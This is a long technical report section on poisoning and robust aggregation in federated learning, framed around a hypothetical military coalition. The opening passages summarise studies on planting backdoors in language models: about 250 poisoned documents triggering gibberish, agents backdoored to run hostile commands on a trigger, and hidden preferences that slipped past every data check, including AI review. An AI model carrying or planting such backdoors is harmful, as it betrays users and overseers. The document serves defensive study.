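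In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of this question up to that time. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter in the main tests. Each model's training data also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

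The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained finished models further. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

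A likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it never contradicts what the model has learned about the trigger. More data can, however, protect against deliberately wrong labels on ordinary inputs, provided the other partners have examples of the same things. If Kish labels six recordings of a military vehicle "civilian", sixty correctly labelled recordings of the same vehicle from the US would probably outweigh them.

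Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In a related test, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

A follow-up by several Anthropic researchers and others, including two of the same authors, found that backdoors can survive later training on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was designed to make an agent run a hostile command when its input contained a trigger. When the trigger was ordinary text, the largest model ran the command at least once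 in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and their general abilities were normal.

Most of those tests used about 100 million poisoned tokens, far more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still sometimes ran the command when the poisoned share was only 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. Because all three models trained on the same amount of text, the study does not show whether the number of poisoned tokens or their share matters.

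Other results from 2026 are mixed. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on a four-billion-parameter model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 made up 49% of the data, and backdoors commonly succeeded from about 1,000. This supports the view that a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model misbehaved even without the trigger, so the backdoor was no longer hidden.

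In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the share of poisoned data mattered for a different kind of attack. They trained models on short, ordinary-looking answers written by another model that had been told to favour something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. The new models picked up the preference even though filters had removed every visible reference to it. In the Catholicism test, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack had no trigger, so adding clean answers could presumably counteract the preference. Inspecting the data might not help. None of the 11 data checks they tried, including a review by an AI model that knew exactly how the attack worked, reliably stopped it.

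Clean training can also remove some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Later training on clean human preferences deactivated it. A coalition could add such a stage after combining its partners' work, but it should not rely on this alone because of the persistence that Hu and colleagues observed.

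These language models were all trained on a single pool of text, as in data-sharing mode. In model-sharing mode, poisoned examples directly affect only one partner's update, and averaging weakens that update in every round, which is why 1,000 copies of the sandal had no effect. The near-constant number of poisoned examples may therefore be higher in a federation, or it may not stay near-constant. A partner with a third of the weight would lose less of its influence than one with a tenth.

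A small, fixed number of poisoned examples would also be hard to find by inspection. Suppose 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in the coalition's vehicle model. If Kish supplied 20,000 examples, a random sample of 100 would have a 72% chance of including at least one of the 250. If Kish supplied a million, the chance would be 2.5%. An inspector who found one might mistake it for an ordinary labelling error.

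Armed forces have begun to consider training language models together, which creates further risks. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation*, list four: a partner could extract another's secrets by questioning the shared model, use the model without contributing, introduce errors into its reasoning about missions and equipment, or spread false information through it. They call all four prompt injection, a term that normally refers to manipulating a finished model through the text it reads. However, their account of false information includes altering training data and parameters, which is poisoning. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how likely any of these threats is to succeed.

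### From millions of phones to five states

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the literature greatly exaggerates the danger of poisoning to large federations. Studies of attacks meant to do general damage commonly assume that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the participants. For a phone keyboard with a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to poison the data on 0.1% of phones or the updates from 0.01%, since someone who could compromise more phones could make money more easily by stealing passwords.

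At these levels, federated averaging still produced usable models. On a standard set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with poisoned data and to 82.9% with poisoned updates. On two other data sets, poisoned updates lowered accuracy by nine and ten points, according to the paper's introduction, and losses of that size would matter to a company. But when the server used simple defences, such as capping the size of each update, accuracy fell by less than one point in most tests, even when the attacker controlled 1% of phones.

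Large federations benefit from selecting only a few phones for each round, because many rounds then include no attacker. Chen and colleagues give the example of a server that selects ten of 100 participants at random. To be 99% sure of controlling at least four of the ten in a given round, an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100. When Chen and colleagues tested published attacks under more realistic conditions, the results became unstable and depended heavily on the data set. Several attacks lost their effect or visibly damaged the model.

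A coalition of five does not have this protection. One hostile partner makes up 20% of the members, which is 200 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for poisoned data and 2,000 times their figure for poisoned updates. It also takes part in every round. The larger share probably matters, because in their experiments poisoned data became effective against capped updates when attackers made up about 10% of the participants. *XFED* (2026) likewise reports that damage grew as the malicious share rose from 1% to 30%, in simulated federations of both organisations and phones.

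Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider federations of organisations, and conclude that poisoned data have no effect on them. They simulated 50 organisations, with a small percentage of users supplying poisoned data. Even when all those users belonged to a few organisations, the many unaffected organisations outweighed them. In a coalition of five, four honest partners would be much less able to outweigh the fifth. The simulation also assumes that the organisations themselves are honest, so it fits a bank with some dishonest customers better than it fits a hostile state.

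They did not test poisoned updates from organisations because they consider such attacks impractical. Banks and hospitals have contracts and professionally maintained software, and a company that sabotaged its partners would risk criminal liability. These are good reasons to worry less about the hospitals in FeTS or the drug companies in MELLODDY. The reasons are weaker for a state such as Kish, although its allies could still expel it and stop sharing intelligence. Kish might also find it easier to mislead its allies with a false report than with a poisoned model.

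The case for optimism also mostly concerns general damage. Shejwalkar and colleagues deliberately exclude backdoors, and note that simple mislabelling can plant one even in federations with advanced defences. A hostile state would probably prefer a backdoor or a few chosen errors, because the coalition would soon stop using a model that performed badly everywhere.

The experiments closest to a coalition of five had one attacker and nine or ten honest participants. They show that a single partner can poison the model when the server takes a plain average, but they used small models and simple images, and nobody has shown the same for a working military system. Plain averaging is still common. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 have no built-in protection against poisoning.

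There seems to be no public record of a partner deliberately poisoning a working federation. This is weak evidence of safety, because few federations have included partners they distrusted, a good backdoor would go unnoticed, and a state that discovered one might keep it secret. Even the accidental errors from Site 48 in FeTS went unnoticed during training.

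## Combining updates so that a bad partner does limited harm

With plain averaging, a hostile partner can move the result anywhere by sending a large enough update. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad updates can move the result. These rules work well when many partners have similar data, but they give much weaker protection to a coalition of three to six partners with different data. They also tend to discard the contribution of any partner whose data contain something the others lack.

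### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose five partners send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20 for one model parameter. The mean is −3.2, so one partner has reversed the direction of the combined update.

The median is the middle value, 1.0. The trimmed mean discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values and averages the rest, where $f$ is the number of bad partners the server prepares for. With $f=1$, it drops −20 and 1.1, leaving an average of 0.97. The server applies both rules to each parameter separately, so the result can combine values from different partners. The geometric median, a variant, treats each whole update as a point and finds the position with the smallest total distance to all the points.

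Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, selects one partner's whole update. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of partners, and it uses the update with the lowest total. With two neighbours, as here, the total is 0.01 for an update of 1.0 and about 878 for the −20, so the server uses 1.0. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the updates with the lowest totals.

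Nearest-neighbour mixing (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023, *Fixing by Mixing*) replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including the update itself, before one of these rules combines them. In the example, the four similar values all become 1.0 and the −20 becomes −4.3, so the median of the mixed values is 1.0.

Now suppose the fifth partner is Kish, an honest partner whose value is 3.0 because its recordings come from the coast.

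| Rule | Fifth value is −20 | Fifth value is 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.2 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mixing, then median | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The median of the other four partners' values would be 1.0 without Kish, so Kish's participation makes no difference under this rule. It barely changes the trimmed mean. Mixing doesn't help either, because it makes the majority more uniform before the median selects one of its values. The rules protect against the −20 but also lose the 3.0 because they assess a value only by its distance from the others.

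### What a rule can guarantee

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues measure robustness with a number $\kappa$. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the updates, let $S$ be any group of $n-f$ partners, and let $\bar{x}_S$ be the average of that group's updates. An aggregation rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every such group,

$$\left\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\right\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\right\|^2 .$$

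The left side is the squared error of the result if $S$ is the honest group. The right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of that group's updates. The inequality has to hold for every group because any of them could be the honest one. If the honest partners all send the same update, the variance is zero and the rule must return that update, whatever the others send. The more the honest updates differ, the larger the error the inequality allows.

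No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose there are five partners, one of them bad, and four send 0 while one sends 1. If the four are the honest ones, their variance is zero and the rule has to return 0. But the bad partner may have sent one of the zeros, in which case the honest updates are three zeros and the 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The rule receives the same updates in both cases, so it still returns 0, and its squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance. This matches the formula with $n=5$ and $f=1$.

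*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists proven values of $\kappa$ for the common rules. The table applies the formulas to federations of different sizes.

| Partners | Bad partners | Lowest possible $\kappa$ | Proven for trimmed mean | Proven for median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 12.0 | 16.0 |
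| 5 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.75 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 4.1 |

With three partners, the trimmed mean and the median are the same rule, so the better figure of 12 applies to both. All the proven values are upper limits, so a rule may do better in practice. For a given amount of disagreement between honest partners, the trimmed mean's guarantee with one bad partner is almost 200 times weaker in a coalition of three than in a federation of 100.

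The number also helps limit the harm to the trained model. *Fixing by Mixing* shows that, after enough rounds, the squared gradient of the honest partners' average loss is at most $4\kappa G^2$, where $G^2$ is a limit on the variance between their gradients. A gradient of zero means training has reached a point where small changes no longer reduce the loss. If the honest partners have identical data, $G$ is zero and the attack does no lasting harm.

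Mixing improves the guarantees of the median and Krum. Without it, their proven $\kappa$ stays above 4 and 6 respectively, even when bad partners are a tiny share. With mixing, $\kappa$ falls roughly in proportion to that share, which is the best any rule can achieve. Small coalitions may not get this improvement. Wang and colleagues report that mixing helps when $f/n$ is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$, which is always less than one ninth, so a coalition with fewer than ten members can't meet the condition even with a single attacker. The condition isn't strictly necessary, since mixing also helped in their tests when the attackers' share was much larger.

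### Why the bad partners must be a minority

When honest partners have different data, some of the error remains however long they train. In the earlier example, the server received the values 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0. If Kish, which sent 3.0, is lying, the honest average is 1.0. If Kish is honest and the partner that sent 1.1 is the attacker, the honest average is 1.475. The five values are the same in both cases, so any value the server chooses is wrong by at least 0.2375 in one of them. In the second case, the attacker can help outvote Kish just by sending a value close to the majority's.

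*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proved strong impossibility results for partners with different data. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, then worked out how the size of the tolerable minority depends on those differences. They assume that the honest partners, $\mathcal{H}$, satisfy

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\left\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_i-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}\right\|^2 \le G^2+B^2\left\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}\right\|^2,$$

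where $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i$ is partner $i$'s gradient and $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the honest average. $G$ limits the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, and $B$ limits how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away from it. No algorithm can guarantee a useful result for all such partners unless

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

Even when this condition holds, there are cases in which every algorithm's loss exceeds the lowest possible honest loss by at least

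$$\frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\left[\,n-2f-B^2 f\,\right]},$$

where $\mu$ describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

If $B$ is zero, the condition only requires that fewer than half the partners be bad. As $B$ grows, the share of bad partners it allows falls. A coalition of five can withstand one bad partner only if $B^2$ is below 3, and a coalition of three only if $B^2$ is below 1.

Collecting more data removes only some of the differences between honest partners' gradients. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, separate two causes of these differences in linear regression. One is chance, because each partner has a limited sample, and its effect shrinks in proportion to the number of examples each partner uses per round. The other is that the relationship between inputs and answers differs from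 partner to partner, which more data does not change. If the US and the UK patrol similar roads, more recordings will bring their updates closer together, but more recordings from the coast will only make it clearer that Kish's data are different.

In a coalition of two, no rule of this kind can help. If the partners disagree and either could be lying, the updates contain no evidence about which one is right.

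With three partners and one attacker, the median always lies between the two honest values, so the attacker can't push a parameter outside that range. But it can choose any point within the range, separately for every parameter. Suppose the American value is 1.0, Kish's honest value is 3.0, and an enemy has taken over the British systems. The enemy can cancel Kish's contribution by sending 1.0, or the American one by sending 3.0. This hardly matters if the two honest partners have nearly the same data, but it matters a great deal if they joined forces because their data differ. The median gives no protection against two attackers out of three.

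A party that trusts its own data can do without an honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert's weighting method, which compares each source with a reference set, still worked when most sources were bad. A small coalition therefore has more reason than a large federation to build a good reference set before relying on a voting rule.

### Keeping each partner's data separate

In data-sharing mode, where the server receives examples, a defence depends on knowing which partner sent each one. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that the server loses this defence if it pools all the examples before cleaning them.

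In a single pool with a fixed share of corrupted examples, some error can remain however large the pool becomes. Suppose an attacker supplies 10% of the examples, and one ninth of all real vehicles are of a certain type. Honest examples of that type then make up 10% of the pool. If the attacker's examples are all of the same type but have the opposite label, there is a tie and the learner has to guess. A wrong guess makes the model fail on 11% of all vehicles. Doubling the pool doubles both sets of examples, so the tie remains. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that the general limit is $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ for a corrupted share $\alpha$.

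If the server knows which partner supplied each example, it can break the tie. When ten partners draw their data from the same source, nine of them will give the vehicle one label and the tenth will give it the other. Konstantinov and colleagues turn this into a filter:

1. The server calculates the discrepancy between every pair of data sets, which is the largest difference in error that any candidate model shows between them.
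2. It keeps each data set that is close enough to at least half of the others.
3. It trains a model in the ordinary way on everything it has kept.

If fewer than half the partners are corrupt, any data set that passes must be close to at least one honest data set. An attacker's data can still pass, but only if every candidate model treats it almost like honest data. The threshold for closeness tightens as the partners supply more examples, because honest data sets then resemble one another more closely. The remaining harm therefore shrinks towards zero, which can't happen when all the data goes into a single pool.

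Suppose there are $N$ partners with $m$ examples each, of whom $k$ are honest, and let $\alpha$ be the corrupted share of partners. Leaving out the terms for the required confidence, the model's error exceeds that of the best available model by at most

$$2s(km)+6\alpha\, s(m),$$

where $s(m)$ is a limit on the gap between any model's error on $m$ examples and its true error. The first term is what the honest partners could achieve together if they knew who they were. The second is the cost of not knowing. For many kinds of model, $s(m)$ falls as one over the square root of $m$, so nine times as much data makes it three times smaller. The table uses this rate and expresses each limit as a multiple of $s(m)$.

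| Partners | Corrupted partners | Limit on excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training alone) | 0 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.41 |

In a federation of ten, an honest party therefore has a better guarantee than it would training alone if one or two members are corrupt, but a worse one if three are. With one corrupt member, federating gives a better guarantee only if there are six or more partners.

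These figures are guaranteed limits, not measured errors. At a limit of 3.41, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a coalition of three with one corrupt member will train a better model than its members could alone, though it may still train a better one. The factor of 6 comes from the method of proof, and typical attacks may do much less damage than the worst one the theorem covers.

The coalition can run the filter without knowing how many partners are corrupt. If none are, the second term disappears and the guarantee is as good as for ordinary training on all the data. However, searching all the candidate models for the largest discrepancy may take a lot of computation, and the theorem doesn't account for this work.

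The guarantee no longer holds if the server merges the data first, even if it then applies a sophisticated cleaning method. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that for any learner that merges first, there is a task with a perfect solution on which an attacker can cause an error above $\alpha/(8(1-\alpha))$ with a probability of more than 5%. With one corrupt partner in ten, this threshold is about 1.4%, regardless of the amount of data. A coalition that shares data should therefore record which partner supplied each example and keep that record throughout training.

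They also prove that if a fixed share $\alpha$ of partners is corrupt, recruiting more partners can't by itself reduce the error to zero. An attack can always leave an error proportional to $\alpha/m$, where $m$ is the amount of data each partner supplies, so reducing that error requires more data from each partner.

The theorem assumes that all honest data come from one distribution, but Kish's data from the coast come from a different one. Their discrepancy from the American and British data would not shrink as Kish supplied more recordings, so the filter would eventually exclude them. The theorem also covers only average error on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them. Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao for partners who see different things but agree on how to label them. Despite corruption, such a coalition can learn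 a good separate model for each partner, but not one good model for all of them.

### Four to six hospitals

Researchers usually test robust aggregation on 20 to 100 simulated partners of equal size. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested eight aggregation rules, including plain averaging, on medical data split by its real sources: heart disease records from four hospitals, breast cancer records from six regions, and skin lesion photographs from six centres. Over 54,214 training runs, every partner and every possible pair took a turn as the attacker.

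Four hospitals are too few for the guarantees of several rules to hold. With $f$ attackers, Krum's guarantee requires at least $2f+3$ partners, which is five for one attacker. Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimmed mean, needs $4f+3$, or seven. With four partners and one attacker, the trimmed mean and the median become the same rule, because both drop the highest and lowest values and average the two in the middle. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) found the same with four partners, and notes that a server can still run Krum with four, but without proof that it will work. With two attackers among four hospitals, no rule is valid.

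Weighting partners by how much data they held caused a worse failure. One skin centre held 53.4% of the photographs. A weighted median returns the value at which half the total weight has accumulated, so it always returned that centre's value. The other five centres had no influence, even when everyone was honest. One of them had 43.1% accuracy on its own patients under the weighted median, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average. These five centres lost almost nothing by leaving the federation, since it had never used their data.

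When the largest centre attacked, the weighted median adopted its malicious updates completely. Malkani also trained without that centre to separate the harm into two parts. The table gives the skin lesion results in percentage points of balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally. Centered clipping starts from a reference point and limits how far any one update can move the result away from it.

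| Rule | Accuracy with no attack | Loss from missing the largest centre's data | Further loss from its attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 49.6 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Median | 44.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Centered clipping | 49.4 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Weighted average | 54.8 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Weighted median | 48.9 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Weighted centered clipping | 54.6 | 15.6 | 16.1 |

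Under the unweighted robust rules, most of the loss came from missing the centre's honest data. Robust aggregation can keep a hostile partner from doing much more harm than an absent one, but it can't replace what that partner would have contributed. The results for heart disease were more extreme. When either of the two largest hospitals attacked, the unweighted median, geometric median and centered clipping lost 15 to 19 points because that hospital's honest data was missing, and at most 2.6 because of the attack itself.

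When nobody attacked, the median lowered accuracy on skin lesions by 5.3 points compared with an average, and Krum lowered it by 26.4. On heart disease, though, the median was slightly better than an average. These rules reduced the influence of whichever partner's updates lay furthest from the rest, and that partner wasn't always small. For heart disease it was the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 patients for training. For skin lesions it was the largest centre, whose influence under the median fell to about half of an equal share. The smallest skin centre gained influence, and accuracy on its own patients rose from 76.6% under an average to 91.3% under a geometric median.

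Robust rules gave little protection on average with only four hospitals. When one hospital attacked, the unweighted robust rules scored between 64.1% and 65.0% on heart disease, compared with 64.3% for a plain average. The robust rules did better with six partners on skin lesions, where an attack lowered the plain average's score by 9.4 points and the robust rules' scores by 2.2 to 5.5 points, averaged over all attackers.

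Average results across hospitals also hid the harm from one kind of attack. Malkani had an attacker send values one standard deviation from the honest mean, well within the normal spread. On heart disease data, this was the mildest attack overall, but the worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median, compared with no measurable loss under a plain average. A coalition that uses a median should therefore check the model separately on each partner's data.

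Malkani recommends either ignoring size when rejecting outliers and then weighting the remaining updates by size, or using unweighted centered clipping. Ignoring size when rejecting outliers matters even more for a coalition with a doubtful member, because Malkani assumes that hospitals report their sizes truthfully, while Kish could exaggerate its size to get a majority of the weight. The tests used simple linear models, and the breast cancer results rest on only 32 deaths in the test data, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

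### Recent tests with very different partners

Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, show how sharply protection can fall when honest partners' data differ. They used ten partners, three of them malicious, to train a network to sort photographs into ten classes. They added nearest-neighbour mixing to each existing robust rule they tested, to give that rule its best chance. In the "different data" tests, each partner had a very uneven mix of classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score about 10.

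| Rule | Similar data, worst attack | Different data, no attack | Different data, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Median | 81 | 77 | 16 |
| Trimmed mean | 81 | 77 | 11 |
| Krum | 80 | 70 | 19 |
| Geometric median | 81 | 77 | 12 |
| Centered clipping | 38 | 77 | 25 |
| PRODIGY | 80 | 66 | 47 |

Most of the rules almost neutralised the attacks when partners had similar data, but did little better than guessing when their data differed. Ergisi and colleagues measured the distances between updates and found that a malicious update could lie closer to an honest one than another honest update did. A plain average was sometimes the best defence against attackers who reversed their updates, because the robust rules occasionally threw out honest partners instead of attackers.

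PRODIGY, their own method, looks for updates that are suspiciously alike, since attackers who work together often send nearly identical ones. It scores each partner on being reasonably close to the others and on the variety among its nearest neighbours, then multiplies the two scores. This suits a federation with several colluding attackers. With only one suspected attacker ($f=1$), however, the group used to measure variety contains only the partner itself, so every partner scores zero and the method can't produce a result. A coalition that suspects only Kish would need a different version.

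Wang and colleagues' method ignores every update beyond a certain distance from the current estimate and averages the rest. The server bases that distance on the typical spread of the updates. They tested the method on handwritten digits with 20 partners, six of them malicious. With half of the data sorted by digit, its accuracy under the worst attack was 93%, compared with 87% for the median. With 70% sorted, it still reached 92%, while the median fell to 9%. The method still works, with a larger error, if the server overestimates the number of attackers, but training can fail if the server underestimates it.

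These results are impressive, but in a small coalition the cut-off could still exclude an honest outlier. In the five-value example, the method would settle on 1.0 and give Kish's 3.0 no weight. The normal spread among 14 honest partners who differ in many ways is wide enough to include most of them, but the spread among four similar partners is too narrow to include a fifth who is unusual.

Centered clipping, the rule that did best among the hospitals, also did badly in some of the newer tests. It scored about 10% under one attack in Wang and colleagues' tests, and it failed when Ergisi and colleagues' attackers sent very large updates. Most of Malkani's attackers, by contrast, sent updates of ordinary size. Clipping limits the influence of a huge update but never removes it, so a persistent attacker can bias the model in every round. A coalition could reject extremely large updates before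 clipping the others.

All these methods require the server to see each partner's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. They can also be beaten by subtle attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues defeated two robust rules when only one participant in ten was an attacker. A Virginia Tech project on federated learning in military networks treats robust learning as one of several layers of defence. Another layer lets partners show cryptographically that the data they submit comply with security policies.

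### Sharing only part of the model

If differences among honest partners weaken the defence, partners can try to combine only the part of the model they agree on. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) split a network in two. The partners jointly train the layers that turn an input into useful features, and the server combines their updates to these layers using a robust rule. Each partner trains its own final layer, which turns the features into an answer, and never sends it to the server.

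The US and Kish might both need to detect the rhythm of an engine, even if one has to tell trucks from buses and the other has to tell patrol boats from ferries. Once each partner has fitted its final layer, honest updates to the shared layers differ mainly because of chance and incomplete training. Toso and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks with more data and more rounds, without the permanent error of a single shared model. The proof requires that one set of features suits everyone, that training starts close enough to the solution, and that the share of attackers is small enough.

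They tested the method on photographs and handwriting with 50 honest and five malicious partners in each round, and on exam scores with 20 honest and five malicious ones. In every test they used mixing with either Krum or a trimmed mean. On photographs, where each partner held two of ten classes, the method raised average accuracy on the partners' own test data to about 88%, which was 38 to 42 percentage points higher than with a single robust model. On handwriting from different people, the gain was 19 to 22 points. On exam scores from different schools, the method reduced the squared error by only 3.5% to 17.7%.

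The gain on photographs partly reflects an easier task, because a final layer trained on two classes only has to tell those two apart. The exam results are probably a better guide for partners who all face the same task. On handwriting, accuracy stayed near 90% under one kind of attack even when the share of attackers rose to five of the fifteen partners in each round. One attacker in a coalition of three is the same share, but leaves only two honest partners to train the shared layers.

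The split also helps Kish's allies, because an attacker can damage the shared features but can't directly alter the American final layer. The US can therefore retrain that layer on data it trusts and see whether the features are still useful. The drawback is that the American final layer won't have been trained on boats. To use the model on the coast, the US would need either its own labelled recordings from there or Kish's final layer, which no robust rule has checked. Each partner can then choose how much of the training to share and how much weight to give it.

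## Choosing between full, partial and no collaboration

A party that doubts its partners can train its own model and let their data influence it only partly. The best amount of influence depends on how much data the party has, how far its partners' data differ from its own, and how many partners may be hostile. A party with few examples often gains from its partners even if some of them are hostile, while one with plenty of data and unusual conditions may do best alone.

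### The collaboration level

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, treat federation as a matter of degree. Each party chooses a collaboration level $L$ between 0 and 1 and looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise

$$(1-L)\,\ell_i(\theta) + L\,\ell_{\mathcal H}(\theta),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the average loss on party $i$'s own data and $\ell_{\mathcal H}$ is the average of all the honest partners' losses, including its own. At $L=0$ the party trains alone, and at $L=1$ it joins the federation fully. Every party ends up with its own model, so the US could choose 0.2 while the UK chooses 0.7.

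Since the party doesn't know which partners are honest, it can only estimate the second part. In each round it sends its current model to every partner, and each partner returns the gradient of that model on the partner's data. The party combines these gradients with a robust rule, such as a trimmed mean, to get $R$. It then adjusts its parameters using $(1-L)g_i + LR$, where $g_i$ is the gradient on its own data, so hostile partners can distort only the $R$ term.

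This method needs much more communication than ordinary federated training, because ten partners train ten models and each partner has to compute gradients for all of them. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge this and use the method mainly to study how much collaboration is worthwhile. A coalition of three could probably handle the extra traffic, but the US would have to share its current model with Kish in every round.

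### The best level for estimating an average

The trade-off is easiest to see when each party only wants to estimate an average, such as the typical speed of vehicles in its region. The party takes $m$ measurements and calculates their average. Its final estimate is $(1-L)$ times that average plus $L$ times a robust combination of everyone's averages. Allouah and colleagues prove a limit on the expected squared error, which can be rearranged as

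$$3\left[(1-2aL+aL^2)\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + L^2 d_i^2 + \kappa L^2\left(\frac{a\sigma^2}{m}+\Delta^2\right)\right], \qquad a = 1-\frac{1}{n-f}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of partners, $f$ is the number of hostile ones, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single measurement. The party's true average is a distance $d_i$ from the true average of the honest partners combined, and $\Delta^2$ is the mean of $d_i^2$ over the honest partners. As before, $\kappa$ measures how far hostile partners can move the robust rule's result.

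The first term is the sampling error. It equals $\sigma^2/m$ for a party that works alone, and full collaboration divides it by the number of honest partners. The second term is the error from using averages that describe other regions. The third term is the harm that hostile partners can do. This harm grows as the honest partners' averages differ more, whether by chance or because of real differences.

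The level that minimises the limit is

$$L^* = \frac{a\sigma^2/m}{(1+\kappa)\,a\sigma^2/m + d_i^2 + \kappa\Delta^2}.$$

For a typical partner, this simplifies to

$$L^* = \frac{1}{1+\kappa}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2/m}{\sigma^2/m+\sigma_h^2},$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance between the partners' true averages. The second fraction is the share of the disagreement between partners that comes from chance. The first reduces the level to allow for hostile partners. With the best possible robust rule, $\kappa$ is $f/(n-2f)$ and the first fraction becomes $(n-2f)/(n-f)$.

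Suppose ten partners each take 20 measurements with a variance of 225, and the variance between their true averages is 4. The sampling variance $\sigma^2/m$ is then 11.25, so without hostile partners the best level of collaboration is $11.25/15.25$, or 0.74. Two hostile partners reduce it by a quarter, to 0.55. If each partner has 200 measurements instead, the best level with two hostile partners falls to 0.16. The table gives the limit on the squared error, omitting a factor of 3 that is the same at every level.

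| Hostile partners | Measurements each | Best level | Error alone | Error at best level | Error with full collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.74 | 11.25 | 3.78 | 4.73 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.55 | 11.25 | 5.80 | 9.35 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.16 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 5.14 |

The limit is a quadratic function of $L$, so it is symmetric around its lowest point. Full collaboration is therefore better than working alone when the best level is above one half, and worse when it is below. In the last row, full collaboration more than quadruples the error, while the best level reduces it by 14%.

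Partners in the same federation may need very different levels of collaboration. With two hostile partners and 20 measurements each, a party whose true average matches that of the honest group should choose 0.69, but one whose average is five units away should choose 0.25. Each party's level applies to all its partners together, so the US would need separate weights, as in Konstantinov and Lampert's method, to give the UK more weight than Kish.

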